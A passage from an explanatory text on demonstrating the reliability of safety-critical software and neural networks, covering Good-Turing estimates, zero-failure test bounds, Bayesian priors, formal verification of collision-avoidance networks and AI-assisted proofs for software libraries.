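The empty-box results measure gaps by their volume. A tester with records from real operation can instead estimate how often the system will meet conditions missing from those records. Suppose an airline logs the weather on ten approaches: five clear, three hazy, one foggy and one with snow. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next approach brings a new kind of weather is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. Fog and snow each occurred once, so the estimate is 2/10, or 20%.

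We can see why by removing each approach from the log in turn and checking whether its weather appears among the other nine. Only the foggy and snowy approaches have weather that does not, so two of the ten would have brought new weather if they had come last. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) derives the estimate in this leave-one-out form. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

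Suppose 20,000 recorded approaches fall into 640 of the camera's 1,000 cells, and 60 of those cells contain exactly one approach. The 360 empty cells make up 36% of the ODD, but the estimated chance that the next approach falls into one of them is only 60/20,000, or 0.3%. With twelve parameters and a trillion cells, almost every approach may be alone in its cell, which would bring the estimate close to 100%. The number of parameters does not affect the zero-failure bound, but it does affect how many of the possible conditions the tests include.

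The estimate has limited precision. *STADS* (2018), a paper that applies the method to software testing, cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/*n*. For 20,000 approaches, this guarantees a typical error of at most 0.7 percentage points, more than twice the estimate of 0.3%. The actual error is often much smaller, but the guarantee is too weak to support a claim of one in a million.

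Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the estimate to decide when to release software. Each report from a trial user counts as one observation and each distinct defect as one kind. They tested the idea on simulated reports of 20 equally common defects:

| Reports | Average estimate | True average chance of an unseen defect | Samples where the estimate was at least the true value |
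|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The average estimate is slightly too high, which is why they call it an upper bound. But a developer has only one sample, and with 25 reports the estimate was too low in 47% of simulated samples. They also note that nobody can estimate the unseen probability consistently without assumptions about the rarest kinds. This limit concerns relative error. An estimate can be close in percentage points and still be wrong by a large factor.

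In *STADS*, the computer scientist Marcel Böhme treats software testing as a search for new species. A *fuzzer*, a program that generates many test inputs, is like a biologist collecting specimens, and a species can be any class of program behaviour, such as executing a particular branch of the code. The Good-Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new species. If no input has caused an error so far, the first one to do so would reveal a new species, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the same estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause an error.

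For this last purpose, the zero-failure bound is often tighter. If ten million independent inputs cause no error and 50 species have appeared once, the Good-Turing figure is five in a million, whereas 3/*N* is 0.3 in a million. Counting species has the advantage of showing whether testing is still uncovering new behaviour, even when nobody can check whether each output is correct. Both figures describe the inputs the fuzzer generates. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, how often a fuzzer finds a defect depends on the fuzzer's randomness and does not indicate how many users will encounter it.

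A single observation of a condition may also not be enough. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to machine-learning systems by setting a minimum number of observations for each condition and estimating the total probability of the conditions that fall below that minimum.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets a much harder target of fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

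A system has to run for 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours without a failure to support this rate with 95% confidence. That would take about 342,000 years with one unit, or 342 years with a thousand units running in parallel. The same reasoning leads to the very long test distances calculated for self-driving cars.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their example was a system with a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> per ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of 10<sup>10</sup> hours between failures. They calculated how long a test would run on average before the first failure:

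| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They regarded more than ten units as rarely affordable, and they noted that observing a single failure would still leave a large statistical error.

The required test time depends on how often the system receives an input. A flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second processes 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so the failure probability per input has to be below 2.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli accepted that such slow systems are testable, but systems that control an aircraft in flight receive inputs far more often.

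Simulation makes it easier to accumulate the required hours. A thousand processors, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours in about four months, and rare-event simulation can reduce the number of runs further. However, the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft in the simulated conditions. If the simulator leaves out a condition that causes a real failure once in ten million hours, the true failure rate is a hundred times the target, and more runs of the same simulator will not reveal it.

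### Debugging and redundant versions

Engineers have tried to avoid these test times with *reliability-growth models*, which use the history of debugging. Testers run a program until it fails, programmers fix the fault, and the cycle repeats. If the failures become rarer in a regular way, a model can extrapolate the trend to predict the reliability of the latest version.

Butler and Finelli applied this idea to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix, 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a curve in which each fix divides the failure probability by about four. On this curve, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from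 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that a trend observed over a few fixes continues while the failure probability falls by a further factor of more than ten billion.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

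Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version gives a wrong output once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, at least two versions are wrong in about three runs per trillion. At one run per second, this is a failure rate of about 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. Testers could establish the one-in-a-million figure for each version in a few million runs.

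This calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that otherwise the failure probability for the same hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts about three joint failures in ten billion hours, but the true rate is one in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers might wrongly take this as evidence of independence. Measuring the joint failure rate directly would require the long tests that the redundant versions were meant to avoid.

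In the best-known experiment on whether program versions fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% level.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that versions written by teams that never communicate can still tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version independently gets half of the hard inputs wrong and all the others right. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If the failures of a given pair were independent across all inputs, both versions would fail together on one input in four million, but they actually do so on one in 4,000. Redundant versions improve reliability, but the improvement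 is hard to quantify for a particular system.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a system that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure is likely to keep going. They used *Bayesian* statistics, which start with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what an observer believes before the test, and update it with the results. To represent an observer with no particular knowledge, they gave every possible failure rate λ equal weight. A system with failure rate λ survives *t*<sub>0</sub> hours with probability e<sup>−λ*t*<sub>0</sub></sup>, so after a clean test the weight of each rate is proportional to this quantity. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over these weights gives

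*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. For a 95% chance of surviving the next *t* hours, the test has to run without a failure for 19 times as long as *t*. For a 50% chance of surviving the next billion hours, it has to run without a failure for a billion hours.

They concede that this prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. But a moderate amount of prior knowledge is not enough. In one of their examples, the test lasts 1,000 hours and the observer wants a 50% chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing. With the type of prior they used, the observer must believe before the test that the chance is already close to 50%. In one such case it starts at 46%, so the 1,000 hours of testing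 add only four percentage points.

### How the assumptions can fail

The zero-failure bound assumes that the runs are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the tests follow the operational profile.

Suppose a simulator replays 1,000 weather recordings 1,000 times each, with slightly different sensor noise each time. If camera failure depends only on the weather, the million runs contain only 1,000 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure probability rises from three in a million to three in a thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that more runs without a failure can reduce confidence when the prior evidence is weak and the assessor does not know how strongly the runs depend on each other.

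If a camera only just meets a target of one failure in 10,000 runs and its runs are independent, it has about a one in 22,000 chance of passing 100,000 runs. Another camera fails in 10% of weather types, but all its tests happened to take place in a single type. It has a 90% chance of a clean record. The longer the clean record, the stronger the evidence for the second explanation over the first.

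A fixed system is one that nobody repairs or updates. A repair may introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) therefore recommends treating a repaired program as new and counting only the runs without a failure since the last repair. If engineers retrain the runway camera after a million approaches, the count goes back to zero.

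Errors in the operational profile can distort the estimated failure rate the most. Suppose the camera always fails when a low sun glares off a wet runway. This happens in one real approach out of 1,000, but the simulator produces it only once in ten million. A million simulated runs then have a 90% chance of producing no failures. If they produce none, the tester reports fewer than three failures per million approaches, when the actual rate is 1,000 per million.

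A tester who knows the size of such an error can correct for it. If no condition is more than *r* times as common in use as in the tests, the limit becomes 3*r*/*N*. In the example, *r* is 10,000, so the million runs support only a limit of 3%. If the tests leave out a condition that occurs in use, no finite *r* exists and the correction fails.

The total difference between the two profiles may be easier to estimate. If the probabilities they assign to any set of conditions differ by at most one percentage point, the true failure probability is below 3/*N* plus 1%. More runs reduce only the first term. To support a claimed failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> this way, the tester would need a profile accurate to within one part in a billion.

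Bertolino and Strigini consider trust in the test profile the main problem with the statistical approach. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that for digital systems it is usually impossible to extrapolate from failure-free operation in one context to a similar one, because small input changes can trigger entirely different behaviour.

The computerised protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which shuts down the reactor in an emergency, had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the system was tested intensively, but the tests did not represent the demands expected in operation, so the assessors could not derive a failure probability directly from them. After considering the tests alongside other evidence, such as an analysis of the code, experts agreed on a weaker claim of one failure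 in 1,000 demands. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that this was enough.

### Modest targets

Many systems do not need a failure rate as low as 10<sup>−9</sup>. For systems that act only on demand, Littlewood calculates that 4,600 demands without a failure support a failure probability of at most 10<sup>−3</sup> with 99% confidence, and that 46,000 support one of at most 10<sup>−4</sup>. Engineers later ran a test of the larger size on the Sizewell software.

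About 4.61 million tests without a failure support a claim, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure per test is below 10<sup>−6</sup>. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) reports that a simple test setup for a control algorithm already in use ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so a single core could run them all in about four hours. Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that even a rough reliability figure improves decisions about the rest of a system.

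In Ashmore's example, an accident can happen if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The mechanical backup has a failure rate of 10<sup>−2</sup> and the third part 10<sup>−5</sup>. If engineers assume that the software practically never fails, they will work on improving the third part. But if they can justify only 10<sup>−2</sup> for the software, the joint failure has a rate of 10<sup>−4</sup> and is the larger danger.

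Ashmore acknowledges that the tests must follow the operational profile and that an automatic check must recognise wrong outputs. For software that runs continuously, the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours, which he says stretches plausibility. His argument therefore does not undermine Butler and Finelli's conclusion about flight control.

Small realistic tests are also valuable because some serious faults are not rare. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples. The first version of the Space Shuttle software had a fault that caused a synchronisation error in more than one start in 100, and the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test would have revealed the Ariane fault.

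Engineers can also design a system so that no part needs an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood describes a complex protection system backed up by a much simpler one. Suppose testing supports a failure probability of 10<sup>−4</sup> for the complex system, and experts are 99% sure, perhaps because of a formal proof, that the simple one contains no faults. Even if a faulty backup failed every time the main system did, the probability of both failing would be only 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 10<sup>−6</sup>. This assumes that faults in the backup are independent of failures in the main system, which Littlewood finds more plausible than two complex programs failing independently.

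### Adding prior evidence

Evidence from a proof, a simple design or a good record with similar products can strengthen a statistical claim, but it is hard to turn into a prior. An engineer may be able to defend a 90% chance that a program has no faults, but not a complete distribution over its possible failure probabilities if it does have faults.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of a prior that the engineer can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how to consider every prior that agrees with the available evidence, update each one with the test results, and report the least favourable answer.

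Suppose the engineer believes with probability θ that the system never fails, and wants to show that the failure probability is at most *b*. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining probability just above *b*, where a system misses the target but is most likely to pass the tests. After *N* clean independent runs, the confidence that the system meets the target is at least

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

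For a target of one failure in 10,000, reaching 95% confidence takes the following numbers of runs:

| Prior probability that the system never fails | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,000 |
| 50% | 29,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

Prior evidence also improves predictions about future use. If θ is 90%, a system that has passed *N* runs has at least a 97% chance of passing another *N*, compared with the 50% that Littlewood and Strigini calculated for an observer without prior knowledge. This minimum falls to 93% for another 10*N* runs and to barely above 90% for another 1,000*N*. Almost all of the confidence in a very long working life therefore comes from the prior.

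The prior itself needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, an observer who started without an opinion about the method should give the next project an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success, or 92% after ten projects. But this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the old products were as reliable as required. Bertolino and Strigini think that a claim of probable perfection can be plausible for a very simple program, or for a specific type of failure that a formal proof excludes. A runway camera with a large neural network is not a simple program, so its developers would need a proof or some other strong argument to justify a high θ.

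*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company gathers evidence by putting autonomous vehicles into service in stages. It limits their use at first, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low, and expands it as safe operation supports stronger predictions. The method relies on later stages resembling earlier ones. If the company expands into a city with snow after testing only in dry weather, its clean record provides little evidence of how the vehicles will behave there.

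## Experiments on systems small enough to check completely

To see what sampling misses, a researcher needs to know where all the failures are. For most systems nobody knows this, but some are small enough to check completely, either by trying every input or by proof.

### Trying every input

A computer can store only finitely many values of a continuous parameter. The common 32-bit floating-point format has 2<sup>32</sup> bit patterns, so a function with one such input can receive about 4.3 billion different values. At 100 million per second, a tester can run them all in 43 seconds.

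Such a test can catch faults that random sampling would almost certainly miss. For example, a common shortcut for rounding a positive number to the nearest whole number is to add 0.5 and drop the fraction. The largest 32-bit number below 0.5 is about 0.49999997. Adding 0.5 to it gives an exact sum halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the computer rounds that sum up to 1, so the shortcut returns 1 instead of 0. This is the only one of the 1.07 billion 32-bit numbers from 0 up to 1 that the shortcut rounds incorrectly. A million random draws from them have a 0.1% chance of hitting it. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3.2 billion draws, three times as many as trying each number once.

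The check is complete only if the output depends on nothing but the input and the tester can recognise every wrong answer. If the function also uses a 32-bit value stored from an earlier call, that value is a second input, and the tester must check 2<sup>64</sup> combinations, as many as for a single 64-bit input. Running all these combinations at 100 million per second would take about 5,800 years. With this many combinations or more, a tester has to group the inputs into cells or find a proof.

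### Counting cells in VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is an open-source research system that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled it on early versions of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for real aircraft (*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2019). Every second, VerticalCAS issues one of nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "do not climb".

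Stefani and colleagues used VerticalCAS to try out their method for measuring coverage. They divided its five variables into intervals and then reduced two of them to a single interval:

| Variable | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Vertical speed of the aircraft | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
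| Vertical speed of the intruder | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 | 1 |

The original intervals give 55,296,000 cells, and the retained ones give 192,000. Two physical rules then removed more cells. The altitude rule drops cells in which the aircraft cannot get within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude in the time left. At 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft covers about 533 feet in ten seconds, so with ten seconds left the rule keeps only altitude differences of up to about 633 feet. When about 26 seconds or more remain, it excludes nothing. The direction rule drops cells in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together the rules leave 76,416 cells.

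The 1.97 million states recorded in their earlier simulations filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%).

Each filled cell therefore holds about 305 records on average. Successive states in a simulated encounter are close together, so many of them fall in the same cell or an adjacent one, and similar encounters follow nearly the same path. Stefani and colleagues also note that nobody had designed these scenarios for coverage. Independent draws spread evenly over the space would have filled far more cells. By the coupon-collector calculation, it would take about 900,000 such draws on average to fill all 76,416 cells, and 1.97 million would leave about seven of the 192,000 empty. About 6,600 would fill as many cells as the records did.

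The share of cells that the records filled fell after the physical rules were applied, because the records had filled 3.85% of the removed cells, a higher share than of the cells that remained. This is possibly because a collision-avoidance system moves aircraft apart, so encounters spend much of their time in states that the direction rule excludes.

The method also lists the 74,415 empty cells, which testers can turn into new scenarios. At 1,000 runs per second, evaluating the system once in each of the 76,416 cells would take 76 seconds. Evaluating it in each of the original 55 million cells would take about 15 hours, so the reduction was not necessary for this system. Stefani and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept for larger ODDs.

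### What the smaller space leaves out

The abstract of their paper gives the reduction as roughly 60%, but this counts only the physical rules. Most of the reduction comes from the two variables they collapsed:

| Step | Cells left | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | |
| Ignore the previous advisory | 6,144,000 | 9 |
| Fix the intruder's vertical speed | 192,000 | 32 |
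| Apply the altitude rule | about 153,000 | 1.3 |
| Apply the direction rule | 76,416 | 2 |

Stefani and colleagues ignore the previous advisory because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft. They write that its role is to keep successive advisories consistent. But in the version of VerticalCAS that Julian and Kochenderfer published, the previous advisory determines which of nine separately trained neural networks runs. A test that reaches a cell with one network does not show how the other eight behave there, so a tester could fill all 76,416 cells without running most of the networks. Including the previous advisory would raise the number of cells to 687,744, and covering them would still take less than 12 minutes at the same speed.

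Julian and Kochenderfer studied only intruders in level flight and removed the intruder's vertical speed from their networks' inputs, so fixing that speed leaves no network input untested. However, the networks give the same advisory whether the intruder is level or climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the ODD in the case study includes both. Filling the reduced set of cells therefore supports a claim about level intruders only. The altitude rule also depends on the intruder flying level. If both aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the rule stops excluding cells at about 13 seconds instead of 26.

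The direction rule is questionable even for level intruders. Suppose the intruder is 200 feet above an aircraft that is slowly descending, with 20 seconds to go. The rule drops this cell because the aircraft are moving apart. But if the network wrongly advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft could reach the intruder's altitude about eight seconds after it attains that speed. A test should find out whether the network gives such advice. The claim that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination therefore assumes that the network gives sensible advice in the removed cells.

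The remaining cells are small, each 30 feet by 200 feet per minute by one second, but Stefani and colleagues concede that one run in a cell does not show correct behaviour in the rest of it. They add that a network may treat neighbouring inputs very differently internally, which counting input cells cannot reveal.

### Proofs that cover a whole box

A proof can cover every point in a cell because it uses the network's internal arithmetic. In many networks, each node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

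Suppose a tiny network takes a number *x* between −1 and 1, calculates ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), and adds them. Its output must never exceed 1.5. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is valid but too weak to prove the requirement. If we split the range at zero, ReLU(−*x*) is always 0 for *x* from 0 to 1, so the output is at most 1. The same reasoning works for the other half. These two short calculations prove the requirement for all of the infinitely many values of *x* in the range, which a million sampled outputs could not do.

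The first bound was too weak because it allowed both nodes to reach 1 at once, which no value of *x* can cause. In a large network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer, and a verification tool has to split the problem many times. It can cut the box of inputs into smaller boxes, but halving every side of a box with *d* inputs produces 2<sup>*d*</sup> of them. It can also split the problem by whether each node is active (its input is positive) or inactive. Once every node's state is fixed, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and standard methods can determine exactly whether any point violates the requirement. But *n* nodes produce up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 nodes.

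Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, and no known method for NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Typical cases can be much easier, because the bounds often show that a node is always active or always inactive within the box, so it does not need to be split.

### The first proofs for collision-avoidance networks

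Katz and colleagues tested their tool, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs. Engineers had developed the networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes, to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faults in a continuous network.

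They checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one:

| Property | Networks | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are better) | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
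| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
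| Three other properties about consistent advice in one region | 1 each | proved | 83 hours |

Reluplex avoided most of the possible cases. Each network has 300 nodes, but the deepest chain of nested splits, averaged over the networks for each property, was never more than 69. The time still depends strongly on the size of the box being checked. Katz and colleagues also tested whether the advisory stays the same throughout a small box around a chosen point. For one point, the check took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01 and about four hours when it could vary by 0.1.

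The violations do not show that sampling had missed a dangerous fault. The engineers judged the 35 violations of the second property acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advisory, even when the intruder is far away. This is further evidence that the previous advisory matters in a test. The violation after "weak left" was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, but simulations had already revealed it. Reluplex improved on sampling in the 130 cases where it found that no violation exists. Even these results fall slightly short of a strict proof because Reluplex used arithmetic with rounding errors, and Katz and colleagues left a fully rigorous version for later.

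### Sampling and proof on the same networks

An annual competition compares the tools that have followed Reluplex. It grew from eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025 to eleven teams and 24 benchmarks in 2026, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

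One of the benchmarks uses the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, now with 186 combinations of property and network. Three tools solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 and found violations in the other 47.

This complete answer makes it possible to grade SobolBox, a sampling tool that took part. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, runs it at evenly spread points, and then uses optimisation to search around the most extreme outputs. It found 42 of the 47 violations and left the other five unresolved. It also correctly reported that the property held in 115 cases. Its developer nevertheless describes such reports as "high-confidence but unsound", because a search may miss the most extreme outputs.

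This weakness seems to have led to wrong answers on another benchmark, whose networks also have five inputs. These networks generate camera images of a vehicle ahead and then estimate its distance. The two leading tools proved 8 of the 21 properties, found violations of 12 and left one open. The sampling tool SobolBox found only 10 violations and received two penalties for incorrect results, probably for reporting that the other two properties held when counterexamples existed.

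Across all the regular benchmarks, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second. The largest network had 138 million parameters. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) wrote that verification could handle either few neurons or few changing inputs, and considered it unlikely to scale to modern networks with millions or billions of neurons.

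The size of a network is a poor guide to the strength of the guarantee, though. One benchmark in the competition covers the entire range of states of a control system, but its networks have only two to six inputs. Checks on image networks usually cover small changes to a single picture. In one benchmark, each colour value may change by at most 1/255. If a runway camera's network passed such a check, its developers would know that it handles every version of one photograph altered within that limit, but not that it handles every approach with a low sun.

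A benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing system shows a possible way to avoid checking thousands of pixels. It connects the controller to a second network that generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values that stand for changes in the surroundings. A tool can then check whole ranges of these four numbers. The result holds for the generated images, which may differ from those a real camera would produce.

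Some networks are hard to verify even on small questions. In tests for one benchmark, α,β-CROWN did not finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks on six image classifiers within 1,000 seconds. Sixty checks chosen to include such hard cases went into the competition, and the best tool solved 38. Eight of the competition's 13 tools also had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, including one for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

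### From single advisories to whole encounters

The properties that Katz and colleagues proved concern one advisory at a time. A system can give reasonable advice at every moment and still let the aircraft collide, for example by changing its advice too often. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore verified entire encounters in VerticalCAS.

They divided altitude difference, vertical speed and time into 653,600 cells, with smaller cells where the aircraft are close. For each cell and each of the nine networks, a verification tool called ReluVal determined which of the nine advisories the network could give anywhere in the cell. It ran a separate query for each advisory, 52.5 million in all, which took 5.54 hours of processor time. Checking all nine advisories for one network throughout one cell averaged about 3.4 milliseconds. In that time, a tester running the network 1,000 times per second could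 sample only three points in the cell.

They then started from all cells 40 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally, calculated every cell the aircraft could enter one second later under any possible advisory, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. No reachable cell contained a near collision, defined as less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. The calculation includes every possible movement and some impossible ones, so the real system must also be safe, as long as the aircraft behave as the model assumes.

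These assumptions are restrictive. If the pilot accelerates exactly as expected, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they meet. If the acceleration can differ by 5 feet per second squared, the minimum separation falls to 101 feet, and if it can differ by 6, the proof fails. The proof also fails if the pilot may respond up to three seconds late. The network can then keep reversing its advice while the pilot follows outdated advisories, and near collisions become reachable in the calculation. Adding a rule against repeated reversals removed these near collisions. Whether a proof of safety succeeds can therefore depend on the history of advisories, which Stefani and colleagues left out of their cells.

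A failed proof does not mean that the real system is unsafe, because the near collisions may exist only in the overestimate. Julian and Kochenderfer do not compare the near collisions with simulated encounters, so we cannot tell from the study whether sampling would have found them.

Computing time rises quickly for harder problems. Checking HorizontalCAS, a companion system that advises turns, took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, even though its designers had fixed the speeds of both aircraft. Dividing each speed range into ten intervals would multiply the time by 100, to about two and a half years on one processor. When the designers allowed for position errors of up to 5%, ReluVal took about a hundred times as long, and they could no longer prove safety.

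In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from control rules already proved safe for unlimited time and check whether the network always obeys them. This avoids following an encounter step by step. For vertical collision avoidance, they proved some scenarios safe and produced a complete list of regions with counterexamples in others. Black-box sampling could find some of these counterexamples, but could not show that the list was complete.

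### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Ordinary software can have far more possible inputs than these networks and still be easier to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tests these libraries by fuzzing.

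EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash at any of the 239 entry points where fuzzers feed data into the libraries. The number of different inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a negligible fraction of them.

A proof can cover many inputs because programs often repeat the same operation. If a loop checks that memory has room before it writes each byte, one argument covers every byte. This rarely works for neural networks, because every node has its own weights.

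According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs during the project that fuzzing, a form of sampling, had missed. One, in the library libexpat, allowed certain inputs to write past the end of a memory buffer. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and a program called Rocq can check them.

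The guarantees apply only to the tested entry points, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a library without these faults can still return a wrong answer. Proving that its answers are right requires a precise specification of the right answer. For the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, a published standard provides one, and OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the code follows it. Bensalem and colleagues point out that machine-learning models usually have no such specification. For example, nobody has specified in terms of pixels which images show a runway.

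## Simulation studies that search for rare failures

Most systems are too large to check completely, so their developers rely on simulation. If a runway camera fails once in a million approaches, estimating the failure probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs of plain random simulation. Rare-event simulation can cut this number by a factor of thousands. But a search that concentrates on one kind of failure leaves fewer runs for the others and may miss them.

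### Reweighting the results

*Importance sampling* draws the runs from a distribution in which failures are more common and then corrects for the change. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of conditions *x* in the operational profile and *q*(*x*) their probability in the tests. Each failing run counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures instead of one, so after *N* runs the estimated failure probability is

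(1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all failing runs.

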